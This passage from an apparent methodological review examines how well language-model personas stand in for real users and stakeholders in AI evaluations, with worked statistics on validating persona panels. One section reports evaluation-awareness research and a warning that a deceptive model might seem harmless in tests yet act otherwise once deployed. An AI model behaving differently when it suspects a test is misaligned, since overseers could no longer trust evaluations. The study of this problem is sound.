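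The 87 percent for specific corrections probably overstates their benefit. The model that wrote them saw the scores for all 18 symptoms, so it could tailor the corrections to those symptoms, and Leins and colleagues then measured success with the same symptoms and raters. They also tested these corrections only with drift-based timing, so they can't say how well the corrections would work on a fixed schedule.

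The study also didn't include any real students. A student with ADHD might mention her difficulties less often once she has described them, so a steady score is evidence that a persona is consistent, but not that it is realistic. A simulated conversation with the churchgoing mother would have the same problem. Suppose her persona objects to the chatbot's first reply and thanks it warmly after the tenth. The chatbot may have answered her concerns, or the persona may have started talking like a polite assistant, and the transcript alone can't show which.

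### What a fidelity score is compared with

Researchers use several measures of fidelity, which can mean how closely a simulated user matches a written description, a medical record or the way people behave. A high score on one of these measures is little evidence of a high score on the others.

The most common measure is a language model judge, which usually reads the conversation and decides whether the simulated user fits the persona description. This measures something close to script accuracy. In the drift experiment, the judges instead scored each stretch of conversation against a list of symptoms, and the researchers compared those scores with the scores from the first stretch. The judges agreed closely with one another, but as with the Rochester actors, a shared bias would also produce close agreement. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test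 of recognising roles in which the best language model was right about 69 percent of the time and people about 91 percent.

Konnelly and colleagues measured fidelity by counting features of style. They wrote eight customer personas, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, and specified how often each should use features such as questions, hedges, polite phrases and capital letters. They then checked whether ranking the personas by how often they used each feature gave the specified order. For example, four personas meant to hedge never, rarely, sometimes and often might hedge in 1, 4, 3 and 9 percent of their sentences. Five of the six pairs are then in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect order scores 1 and a random one about 0.

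For some models, specifying rates worked much better than describing a personality. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.24 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 5, but it stayed near zero for the Gemini models. The prompts with rates also contained rules against sounding like an assistant, and those rules accounted for part of the gain. A second measure tested whether two conversations by the same persona were more alike than two by different personas. GPT-5-mini improved from slightly below chance (50 percent) to 64 percent.

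Both measures are easy to run and repeat, but they compare the personas only with their specifications and with each other. If all eight personas hedged ten times as often as real customers, they could still get a perfect score for order. Konnelly and colleagues noticed that the models often met their targets mechanically, for example by repeating "Thank you so much!" or starting sentences with "um".

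Experts can also check for plausibility. In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the records of real visits to general practitioners and gave them traits such as impatience, distrust or a poor memory. Two senior physicians read 32 of these patients' conversations alongside the records and assigned traits. They judged 96.9 percent of the patients' messages consistent with the record and 93.8 percent plausible for a real patient. They also judged that the patient's behaviour fitted the assigned traits in 87.5 percent of the conversations.

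The physicians agreed closely on all three questions. For the first, they compared the simulated patient with facts about a real one, for the second, with their own idea of how patients talk, and for the third, with a description that the researchers wrote. None of the questions required them to compare the simulated conversation with what the real patient said, so every message could be plausible even if the simulated patients as a group were far more polite or forthcoming than real ones.

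How much realism a simulation needs also depends on its purpose. In *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 medical students, who cared less about natural dialogue than about whether a simulated patient suited the skill they were practising. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot will treat the public, however, needs simulated conversations that resemble those the public would have with it.

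### Good and bad shopping assistants

Google's *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real people in conversation. The researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes or shoes with an AI assistant. They sent about a fifth of the tasks, without telling the participants, to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a weakened search. Afterwards, participants went back through each conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn.

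People reported frustration at a rate of 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. The researchers could therefore test whether simulated users reacted to the bad assistant as people did. This matters because developers often want to test a new assistant that behaves differently from any that people have used.

They built three simulated users with Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included advice such as leaving if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations at every turn. The third was a model fine-tuned on the human conversations. To test reactions to bad service, they limited the second and third simulators' human data to conversations with the good assistant, then had both simulators talk to the bad one.

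In *ConvApparel*, Google's summary of the project, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the simulator with only a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The two that learned from human conversations became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more of its suggestions, although they had never seen anyone deal with that assistant. They were also closer to people in message length and in how often they accepted a recommendation. They evidently learned something from the conversations about how people react that instructions in a prompt did not convey.

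A classifier trained on human and simulated conversations could still identify nearly all the conversations from these simulators, partly because of their flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking. A language model without this training often did poorly at the same task. Another language model, which judged how users felt, detected that people were less happy with the bad assistant but exaggerated the difference. Such a judge may also overstate a simulated user's frustration.

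The participants knew that the assistant was an experimental prototype and might perform poorly, so they may have been more patient than ordinary shoppers. Even so, a developer could copy the study's use of a bad assistant to check personas. Before trusting a persona of the churchgoing mother to test a respectful chatbot, the developer could have both the persona and some real mothers talk to a dismissive one. If the mothers get angry but the persona thanks the dismissive chatbot for the helpful information, then the persona's thanks to the respectful chatbot are very weak evidence that real mothers would like it.

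### Tested models that suspect a test

If a classifier can recognise simulated conversations, the model being tested may be able to as well. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real-world ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifiers also recognised existing safety tests, which suggests the model already represents these tests as artificial. The results show that information separating tests from real use is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

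*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports results that the UK AI Security Institute obtained with Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Opus 4.6 recognised 80 percent of the evaluations as tests, up from 72 percent for the previous model. But it mentioned suspecting a test in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. As with doctors who suspect that a patient is an actor, the detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test.

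A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Kahan's young doctors apparently did when they spotted an actor. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless during an evaluation and act otherwise once people are using it. The result can mislead even if the model isn't deceptive. A chatbot might give the simulated mother an unusually careful and balanced answer because her message resembles a test of religious bias, but give a careless one to a real mother who mentions her church in passing.

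Researchers who send actors to clinics can discard the visits in which a doctor reports suspecting that the patient was an actor. A developer can't rely on that method with a model that recognises four tests out of five but mentions being tested in about one interaction in forty.

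## Evaluations in which personas already speak for stakeholders

Researchers have already built evaluations in which a language model judges in place of a stakeholder. In a test of electricity networks and rescue drones, they wrote the stakeholder's priorities into the prompt. For a dataset of 1,586 synthetic Americans, they assumed which answer each person would prefer. In a study of AI policy, they adjusted a prompt until the model's ratings resembled those of ordinary people. Only the policy study compared the model's judgments with those of the people it stood in for, and its final results still depend on unchecked ratings.

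### Priorities written into the prompt

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for the scenarios that matter most for judging whether an autonomous system behaves ethically. In one application, each scenario is a plan for placing small power sources in a model electricity network. A simulation scores each plan on its cost, how well it serves rural and neglected areas, how well it keeps the voltage up, and how even the voltage is.

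GPT-4o then compares the scores of two plans and picks one on the stakeholder's behalf. A statistical model estimates the stakeholder's preferences from these choices and proposes the next two plans. It favours plans the stakeholder will probably like and those whose scores or appeal are still uncertain. Parashar and colleagues use a language model because people can make only a limited number of comparisons and unbiased experts are expensive and hard to find.

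The prompt gives a rule instead of describing a person. The model is told to prefer the plan that serves neglected areas better, or the cheaper plan if the two are within 0.5 points of each other. A few lines of code could apply this rule, so the language model adds no knowledge of what stakeholders want.

Parashar and colleagues measured success with a formula, the score for neglected areas minus half the cost, which only approximates the rule. Suppose plan A scores 0.9 for neglected areas and costs 0.8, while plan B scores 0.6 and costs 0.4. Plan B is better under the rule, because the scores are within 0.5 points of each other and B is cheaper, but plan A is better under the formula, by 0.5 to 0.4. Still, their search beat the other methods on this formula, and a ranking based on GPT-4o's own choices showed roughly the same trends. This is good evidence that the search finds the kind of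 plan the researchers specified.

In the firefighting drone application, changing the model, the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the output barely affected the results. Parashar and colleagues take this as support for using language models as stand-ins, but this consistency shows reliability, not validity. The prompt also told the model to prefer scenarios in which fire spreads easily and the fire retardant does more damage, because harder tests are more useful. That is a tester's preference, which people whose houses are on fire would hardly share.

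A language model has more to decide when stakeholders disagree. Parashar and colleagues listed what four parties care about, such as cost for market operators and fairness for community advocates, and asked the model for a fair compromise. When they deleted cost from the utility operator's list, the search settled on plans that cost more and served neglected areas better. The result therefore depended on what the researchers thought a utility operator wants, and they consulted no real operators or advocates. They showed that the method adapts to different descriptions of stakeholders, which is not enough to support their conclusion that it adapts to different stakeholders.

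Parashar and colleagues make only one comparison with human data, on travel between Sydney and Melbourne. After reading data on 12 real travellers, the model judged which of two simulated travellers was more likely to fly. The travellers it picked resembled real flyers in group size, but their average wait was nearly twice as long and their income about 50 percent higher. Parashar and colleagues attribute these differences to the simulator that generated the travellers. Even a perfect match would show only that the model can predict who flies, not what people consider fair.

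### Preferences assumed in advance

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built synthetic people to test whether language models can serve users with different values. They took attributes such as age and income from individual records in a US Census Bureau survey and added personality scores, values and quirks. GPT-4 filled in further details and helped remove contradictory profiles. The test's 3,868 questions, many of them controversial, came from a dataset of real people's conversations with language models.

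To assign each persona's preferences, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a question without seeing the persona, then rewrite its answer to reflect the persona's values. They recorded the rewritten answer as the preferred one in each of 317,200 pairs. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96 percent of the time. But GPT-4 had written both, so this mostly shows that it can recognise which answer it tailored to the persona. The churchgoing mother might well prefer the chatbot's plain list of reasons for and against to a version full of references to her faith.

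In a check with people, 80 participants each imitated one of 20 personas and chose answers to ten questions. GPT-4's choices agreed well with theirs, with kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which shows that GPT-4 and people interpret a description in much the same way. But the study did not match participants to personas, so a student could have been imitating a retired farmer. A model and an outsider may agree because they share a stereotype. Wang and colleagues found that models' personas of some groups resembled outsiders' imitations more than what members of those groups wrote.

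Castricato and colleagues conclude that personas can provide "a realistic and scalable testbed" without human participants. This assumes that real people who fit the descriptions would choose the same answers as the personas, which the researchers did not test. They do acknowledge that the simulated preferences may differ from real ones, and that role-play may work less well for marginalised groups.

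The benchmark gives a model credit when a second model judges that the answer needs no further tailoring to the persona. Models that received no information about the persona succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question. A developer can use such a test to compare ways of personalising answers, but a high score shows only that the model uses a description well, and the person described might still dislike the answer.

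### A panel tuned to people's ratings

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) had much better human data. The study looked for policies against three harms of AI in the news: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the policies in an earlier study and rated how much they wanted each one. The researchers, who included experts in law and journalism, estimated the costs. A language model estimated how much less harmful the situation would seem to ordinary people if the policies became law.

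The model, o3-mini, started from a short story about one of the harms, set in 2029. It rewrote the story as if a set of policies were in force, then rated both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for how many people the harm affects. The fall in the ratings was the benefit of those policies. Each set of policies then received a total score:

*α* × benefit − *β* × cost + *γ* × public support

The user chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. The public had suggested 31 policies for political manipulation alone, which gives over two billion possible sets. A genetic algorithm searched these sets by repeatedly combining and altering the more promising ones.

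Barnett and colleagues prompted the model to produce the ratings by setting up a panel of five judges: a concerned citizen with children, a venture capitalist, a media manager, a foresight analyst and a professor of communication. Four of the five were professionals, which is odd for predicting ordinary people's ratings, but Barnett and colleagues could use whichever combination of judges came closest to those ratings. The personas therefore served more to tune the output than to represent stakeholders.

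They refined the prompt on stories that had each been rated by six or seven people, then tested it on 18 stories with ratings from 109 Americans. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These are strong results, but with only 18 stories, the true correlation for severity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

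The model was less accurate for stories on which people disagreed, so its ratings are a better guide to the average view than to a minority's. Barnett and colleagues found no consistent differences between demographic groups, and the model did not fit any group significantly better than another. But about 13 participants were Black and each person rated six stories, so each story had roughly four ratings from Black participants, which is enough to detect only a very large difference.

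These correlations show how well the model rates individual stories, but not how well it predicts the fall in a rating when policies are added. The search relies on those predictions to choose policies. A model could tell mild stories from severe ones and still misjudge how much a labelling law would reassure people. Any search for the highest score also tends to favour sets of policies whose benefits the model overestimates. Two Claude models predicted similar falls, but they may share the same errors, as models often do.

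This matters most when the user weights the model's ratings heavily. When only the predicted benefit counted, the search chose 11 policies on average, often including some that the experts considered illegal or technically impossible. With equal weights, it chose one or two. Barnett and colleagues present the results as a starting point for deliberation and reject simulating public opinion without human data to build on.

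### Unspecified populations

Researchers have to say which people a persona represents before anyone can check it against them. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona papers from leading AI conferences and found that many did not say this clearly. In 43 percent, the target was an undifferentiated "general population". Only 35 percent discussed in their main text whether the personas were representative, and about half mentioned no demographic attributes there. Gender appeared in 25 papers, religion in 12 and disability in five.

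The conversations were often unrealistic too. In 60 percent of the papers, the researchers constructed whole interactions that real users would be unlikely to have. For example, one prompt asked the model to suppose that there is a politically liberal person who opposes military expansion.

The review covers all kinds of persona research, including work on keeping a chatbot in character, so these figures are not a failure rate for value evaluations. Some of the personas were film characters, who don't need to represent anybody. But if a value evaluation doesn't specify which population its personas represent, there is no right answer to compare theirs with. The churchgoing mother could stand for evangelical mothers in rural Ohio, for religious parents across the United States or for everyone who uses the chatbot, and these groups may well disagree about its reply.

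Batzner and colleagues also recommend judging separately whether the personas resemble the population and whether the experiment resembles real use. Castricato's personas have realistic ages and incomes because these came from census data, but that doesn't make their preferences realistic.

### When people approve of their own agents

A developer could try to avoid misrepresenting stakeholders by letting them correct their own personas. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this for home energy with 12 people in the UK. Each person got a preference agent, a language model that answers on their behalf.

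GPT-5 used each participant's survey answers about their values, personality and home to write a description of them. In an online interview, the participant corrected the description, answered questions about three scenarios and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the description was revised to include what the participant had said, and the agent tried again. Participants and agents then separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

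Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. The agents did much worse on the new questions. Some took the same side as their person throughout, while others hardly ever did. No agent gave a neutral answer, although people sometimes did, and agents were more likely to express strong support or opposition. On numerical questions, the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale, while people's answers varied widely.

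Some errors consistently went in one direction. One question asked about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power is available. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents talked about managing the grid.

The participants had not seen these answers when they gave their approval, but they had seen the interview, where they could correct an agent until its answers improved. Fell suggests that two biases also contributed: the Barnum effect, which makes general statements seem personal, and the IKEA effect, which makes people value things they helped build.

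Some participants also moved towards their agent's opinion. One thought that discounted energy for struggling households should depend on when they use it, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that such households can find it hard to change their routines. The participant then said the agent had "very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The participant approved of the agent's response even though it had not predicted their opinion, perhaps because it was persuasive or sounded more considerate.

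Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine", but the study can't show that taking part caused the extra trust, because it had no comparison group whose agents were made without their help. Some mismatches may also be noise, since people often have no settled opinion on unfamiliar subjects like energy tariffs, but noise alone probably wouldn't make the agents so similar and decisive.

Approval is a weak check on fidelity even without these biases, because each person sees only one agent. Suppose all 12 agents answer, "I'd support it if people can opt out." Every participant might find that close enough, even if four would have said yes, four no and four that they didn't know. All the agents would pass, even though their answers show none of the participants' disagreement. The churchgoing mother might also approve of another mother's persona as readily as her own. To find out whether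 the persona predicts her answer, the developer has to record her answer before she sees the persona's.

### What an accurate persona still can't do

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 proposals for replacing human participants with language models, including three commercial products. Fourteen of the proposals mention speed, eight mention cost, eight mention more diverse data and six mention protecting participants from harm. The paper accepts that better models may overcome many of the current errors. Its deeper objection is that taking part gives people some power over the result, and even an accurate simulation would pass that power to the developer.

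Human participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain or resist. If they see something unethical, they can go to a regulator or a newspaper. Agnew and colleagues are especially critical of proposals to simulate groups that researchers have long excluded or exploited, because simulating these people, even to remedy their exclusion, still leaves them out of the research.

Even a perfectly accurate persona can't consent for the person it represents. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because predicting the patient's answer doesn't give the surgeon permission. Similarly, a persona might predict perfectly that the churchgoing mother would accept the chatbot's reply, but she still wouldn't have agreed to it.

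The real mother can also object to the question. She might say that a chatbot shouldn't advise parents on this subject, or ask what the company does with the information about her son. A persona could generate the same objections, but the developer could delete them and nobody would complain. If the company ignores the mother, she can tell her church or a journalist.

Replacing real participants with personas loses more when those participants would have had more power. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that much so-called participation gives people no real influence. A crowdworker who rates six stories for $3 can leave the study but can't stop a policy, so replacing her loses less than replacing a parents' representative with a say over the product. Some tests, such as checking whether the chatbot remembers how many children a user has, don't need anyone to consent on behalf of a group. The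 objection is strongest when a company uses personas to claim that stakeholders have accepted its product, which is like treating the agreement of an actor playing a patient as the patient's consent to an operation.

### Early tests when nobody would be asked

Defenders of personas can reply that the realistic alternative is often to ask nobody. A small team can't recruit evangelical mothers every time it changes a prompt. Agnew and colleagues themselves say that cheap simulated data would be especially helpful to researchers outside large companies. Some tests, such as trying out different replies to someone who is suicidal, could also harm real participants. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes a generator of detailed synthetic profiles that lets researchers assemble specialised groups for such tests without using sensitive data about real users.

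A persona doesn't have to be accurate to be useful here, because the developer can check the problems it raises. Suppose one of 200 personas complains that the chatbot assumes every parent wants their child to attend the lessons. The developer can reread the chatbot's reply, and if it does make that assumption, the complaint is useful even if no real mother would have phrased it that way. But if none of the 200 complains, the developer has learned little about real mothers, because personas are often too similar to one another and too polite.

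This defence works only if no real people would otherwise have been asked, and cost is sometimes a poor reason not to ask them. Barnett and colleagues paid their 109 participants about $330 in total, roughly the price of two to five runs of their simulation at $60 to $180 each. A team that feels it has already consulted stakeholders through personas may skip a human study it could easily have afforded.

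People may also give up their say voluntarily. Most of Fell's participants were comfortable with companies and governments using their agents in future. An energy company could then truthfully say that its customers had agreed to let agents represent them, even though those agents supported slower car charging that the customers opposed.

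## Checking a persona panel against real people

A developer can find out whether a panel of personas represents religious parents only by asking religious parents the same questions. The personas may then reduce the number of human answers needed, but in most studies so far they did so only slightly. Medical programmes have worked out much of the procedure for such a check, although they could compare their actors' performances with scripts.

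### What carries over from medicine

Written targets work for facts, such as the churchgoing mother having three children. They can also state what she shouldn't reveal until the chatbot asks, which Tamblyn's training materials left out. It is reasonable to check at least a random tenth of the conversations, following Abshire and colleagues' advice for actors.

Language models playing personas can also be corrected, but while an actor can remember a correction next time, a language model usually starts each conversation afresh. If it uses the wrong words, the developer has to write the correction into the prompt and rerun old conversations to see whether it caused new errors. Publishing the results of these checks separately from the chatbot's score also helps. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, does this, but a language model does most of the checking,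 so that model's errors could affect the audit too.

In a test similar to Pangaro's use of fake students whose correct scores were already known, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, deliberately weakened a customer-service agent, for example by limiting how much it could write, until its success rate fell from 66 to 5 percent. The average score from a language model judge that could see the agent's actions and the task fell from 0.54 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ratings of customer satisfaction hardly changed. The developer of the family-advice chatbot could likewise include replies that mock religion. If a persona of a devout mother accepts them, its verdicts on the other replies deserve little trust.

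Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because good and terrible replies are easy to tell apart. In *GAUGE*, the main judge's ranking of 25 agents closely matched their ranking by success rate, with a correlation of 0.94. But the judge preferred the worse agent in 31 percent of pairs whose success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, compared with under 1 percent of pairs whose rates were far apart. Two drafts of the same reply are likely to be close in quality.

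The script can't be used in the same way when personas act as raters, because a scripted verdict would only be the developer's guess. A pass mark like the 90 percent in the cancer-pain study is therefore meaningless for verdicts until there are verdicts from real parents to compare them with.

Parents' verdicts are the right test of whether parents accept a reply, but not of whether the reply is correct. Three people read conversations for Bodhwani and colleagues. The agent had failed in 57.5 percent of the conversations that satisfied them and 57.3 percent of the whole sample, so their satisfaction did not help predict whether the agent had succeeded. Parents could similarly approve of a respectful reply that misstates their legal right to withdraw a child, so the developer has to check replies against the law separately.

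Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, object to asking users whether a reply reflects their values, because users' answers also depend on other qualities of the reply. They instead had a language model rate how strongly each reply expressed 19 values, such as tradition or achievement, and compared the ratings with users' answers to a values questionnaire. When 51 people rated a sample of the replies, their ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with the model's. This is a sensible way to study which values a text expresses, but a user can share a reply's values and still find it patronising. A developer who wants to know whether users accept a reply therefore needs their verdict on the whole reply.

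### Errors that the persona and the chatbot share

A persona and the chatbot it judges may be the same language model with two different prompts, so they can share the same mistakes. Suppose the model has learned in training that "speak to the teacher first" is always considerate advice. The chatbot will give that advice and the persona will approve of it, even if mothers who have already spoken to the teacher find it dismissive.

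Using the same developer's models as both evaluator and agent can affect scores, but not always in the same direction. Bodhwani and colleagues estimate that a judge favoured agents from its own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, replaced Claude as both the simulated user and the judge, first with a Gemini model and then with a GPT model. All three agents scored lower with each replacement, and Claude ranked first every time. With GPT in both roles, the GPT agent lost 13.1 points and the other two lost 25.0 on average, which looks like favouritism. But with Gemini in both roles, the Gemini agent lost more than the others, 7.9 points compared with 5.2.

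Using another developer's model to play the persona is an easy precaution, but models from different developers also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are of similar size, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8 percent, compared with 32 percent for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2.

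Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate. Some shared errors would affect particular groups of parents. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), nearly all the evaluator models gave some of their highest scores to answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic and some of their lowest to answers in English, French, Spanish and Italian. A chatbot could therefore appear to serve Arabic-speaking parents especially well because most available evaluator models share a bias. Asking Arabic-speaking parents would reveal this, but adding more models to the panel would not.

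### A full check with religious parents

Published validations are a poor substitute for a new check. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. In 35, the researchers compared only averages with human data, in 11 they also compared the spread, and in six they compared individuals' answers. None of those six papers reported how well the average answer would have matched the individuals' answers.

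*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains that a panel that closely matches real people on one set of questions may not match them on the next. The model may have seen the earlier questions in training. Its errors may also be small on average but related to the difference the researcher wants to study. Suppose personas of evangelical parents rate a reply 0.3 points too high and those of Catholic parents rate it 0.3 points too low. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is right, but the difference between the groups is off by 0.6 points.

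The closest large check so far is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chat models and judged them without knowing which was which. The same people had given their preferences two years before in a study called PRISM. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. The personas roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the models, which is modest evidence because there were only four to rank. They predicted individual judgments much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. They also brought up different topics than the real participants did, resembled one another too closely, and were more influenced by a reply's position.

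Suppose the developer of the family-advice chatbot has 1,100 replies to parents' questions about school and wants to know how acceptable religious parents find them. The results in this example are invented.

The developer first defines the population as parents in the United States who have a child in school and attend services of any religion at least weekly. This leaves out devout parents who rarely attend, so the results won't apply to them. The developer recruits 300 parents from this population and builds a persona of each from a short questionnaire.

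Next, the developer picks 100 of the 1,100 replies at random. If the developer chose only replies that look risky, they would learn little about the rest, unless they recorded each reply's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly. Each parent rates ten replies from 1 to 5, and each reply gets 30 ratings. The parents see the replies in shuffled order and don't see the personas' ratings. This would cost about $1,500 at the rate Barnett and colleagues paid, though a narrower group would probably cost more.

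The developer should write and adjust the persona prompt using replies that are not part of the check, then leave it unchanged. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment that used one random sample of scenarios to choose the prompt and another to measure its accuracy. If the same replies served both purposes, the developer could try fifty prompts and pick one that scored highest by chance.

Two weeks later, 60 of the parents rate the same replies again. Suppose their personal deviations on the two occasions correlate at 0.6. The retest ceiling is then 60 percent, meaning that even a perfect predictor could explain only 60 percent of the variation in the parents' deviations on one occasion. The personas' deviations correlate with the parents' at 0.2, so they explain 4 percent of it (0.2 squared). The retest correlation needs no squaring because both of a parent's ratings contain noise,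 whereas a perfect predictor would contain none.

The developer then compares several ways of predicting a parent's rating.

| Prediction | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The same average for every reply and parent | 1.10 |
| Persona of a random other parent | 1.04 |
| Persona of another parent of the same religion | 0.97 |
| The parent's own persona | 0.95 |
| Other parents' average for that reply | 0.85 |
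| The parent's own other rating | 0.76 |

Even a random parent's persona predicts a parent's verdicts better than using a single average verdict for every reply, so the personas contain some information about which replies parents like. Reassigning the personas at random makes them less accurate, so they also contain information about individuals. But reassigning them among parents of the same religion barely changes their accuracy, so most of the information about individuals is their religion. The average of other parents' verdicts on the same reply predicts better than any persona. Given these results, the developer could use the personas to find replies that parents are likely to dislike, but shouldn't claim that Ruth's persona can stand in for Ruth.

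These errors don't measure how many parents object. If 22 percent of the parents' ratings are 1 or 2 but only 6 percent of the personas' are, the panel misses most of the objections, whatever its average. The developer should also compare ratings by religion and sex. If 30 of the 300 parents are Muslim, each reply has only about three ratings from Muslim parents, too few to judge any one reply. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum for human data, because the amount needed depends on the subgroup and how much people's answers vary, among other things.

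A developer who wants to know why parents object needs another test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted statistical models to simulated employees' answers and used them to predict real employees' answers. The predictions were worse than guessing the average, with an R² of −0.14. Models fitted to real answers had an R² of 0.28. A developer using a persona panel could similarly conclude that parents dislike a reply's tone when they actually dislike its advice.

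The checks so far cover only single replies. To check later turns, some of the parents and their personas hold whole conversations with the chatbot and rate its second and tenth replies. If the parents' ratings fall by half a point between those replies while the personas' ratings rise, the personas have probably started to act like polite assistants, and the developer should use only their early ratings.

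Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the check whenever the set-up changes, instead of on a fixed schedule. For the family-advice chatbot, that means after an update to the chatbot, the model playing the parents or the persona prompt. The developer could begin with a smaller sample of replies and repeat the whole check if the results have changed.

### Correcting many persona ratings with a few human ones

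After the check, the developer has 100 replies that both parents and personas have rated and 1,000 that only the personas have rated. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines the two sets. It takes the personas' ratings of all the replies and corrects them using the errors observed on the 100 that parents also rated.

Let *H* be the parents' average on the 100 replies, *p* the personas' average on the same replies, and *P* the personas' average on the other 1,000. The estimate of what parents would think of the chatbot's replies in general is:

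*H* + *λ*(*P* − *p*)

The weight *λ* determines how much the personas count. Suppose the parents' average is 3.5, and the personas' averages are 4.2 on the 100 replies and 4.1 on the rest. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 3.5 + (4.1 − 4.2) = 3.4. The personas rate the replies 0.7 points too high, but this error is in both *P* and *p*, so it cancels out. The personas affect the estimate only by indicating that the 100 replies were slightly better than the rest, so the parents' average on them is probably a little too high.

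How much this helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between human and persona ratings. Let the human ratings have a variance of 1 and the persona ratings a spread *k* times as wide. If the personas rate a very large number of extra replies, the variance of the estimate is:

(1 + *λ*²*k*² − 2*λρk*)/*n*

With *λ* = 0, the variance is 1/*n*, the same as without any personas. The best choice, *λ* = *ρ*/*k*, lowers it to (1 − *ρ*²)/*n*. At best, *n* human answers combined with personas give an estimate as precise as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) human answers alone.

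The weight *λ* matters when the personas' answers correlate only weakly with real people's. With the Megastudy's weak correlation and *λ* = 1, adding the personas would make an estimate from 1,000 people only about as precise as one from 880 people without personas. A well-chosen *λ* prevents this loss, though the developer has to estimate it from the human answers too.

### How many people a persona panel is worth

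How much personas help depends heavily on whether the developer wants to survey fewer people or ask fewer questions. To estimate how religious parents rate one particular reply while surveying fewer of them, the developer needs personas that predict how those parents differ from one another. In the Megastudy, the squared correlation (*ρ*²) between personas' and people's answers was 0.044 for such differences. At that level, adding personas to a survey of 1,000 people would make the estimate about as precise as surveying 1,046 people without personas.

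To estimate the average over many replies, the developer needs personas that predict which replies get higher ratings. Across the questions in the Megastudy, the models' averages correlated with people's at 0.774, which gives a *ρ*² of 0.60. At that correlation, putting 100 questions to people and adding the personas' answers would give as precise an estimate as putting about 250 questions to people alone. That figure assumes an unlimited supply of extra questions for the personas. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of variance removed as *ρ*²/(1 + *n*/*N*), where *n* is the number of items people answered and *N* is the number that only the personas answered. With 1,000 extra questions, the 100 would be equivalent to about 220.

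Both correlations come from survey research, not from value evaluations. The Megastudy's questions covered very different topics, so some got much higher answers than others. One chatbot's replies to parents are probably more alike, which would make it harder to predict which ones people would rate higher. The Megastudy also averaged answers from many more than 30 people per question. Averages from only 30 people would be noisier, which would lower the correlation further.

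Most attempts to use personas to reduce the number of human participants have produced small gains. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments with personas built from the Twin-2K-500 records. In one, changing how a choice was described shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the personas' by 0.94, a fairly good match. But within each version, the correlation between people's answers and their personas' answers was 0.003, so the personas could not have replaced any participants. The median correlation was 0.028, at which adding personas makes an estimate from 1,000 people about as precise as one from 1,001 people alone. In the best experiment, the correlation was 0.260, which raises the equivalent to 1,072 people. To cut the number of participants by a tenth, a researcher needs a squared correlation (*ρ*²) above 0.1, or a correlation of at least 0.32.

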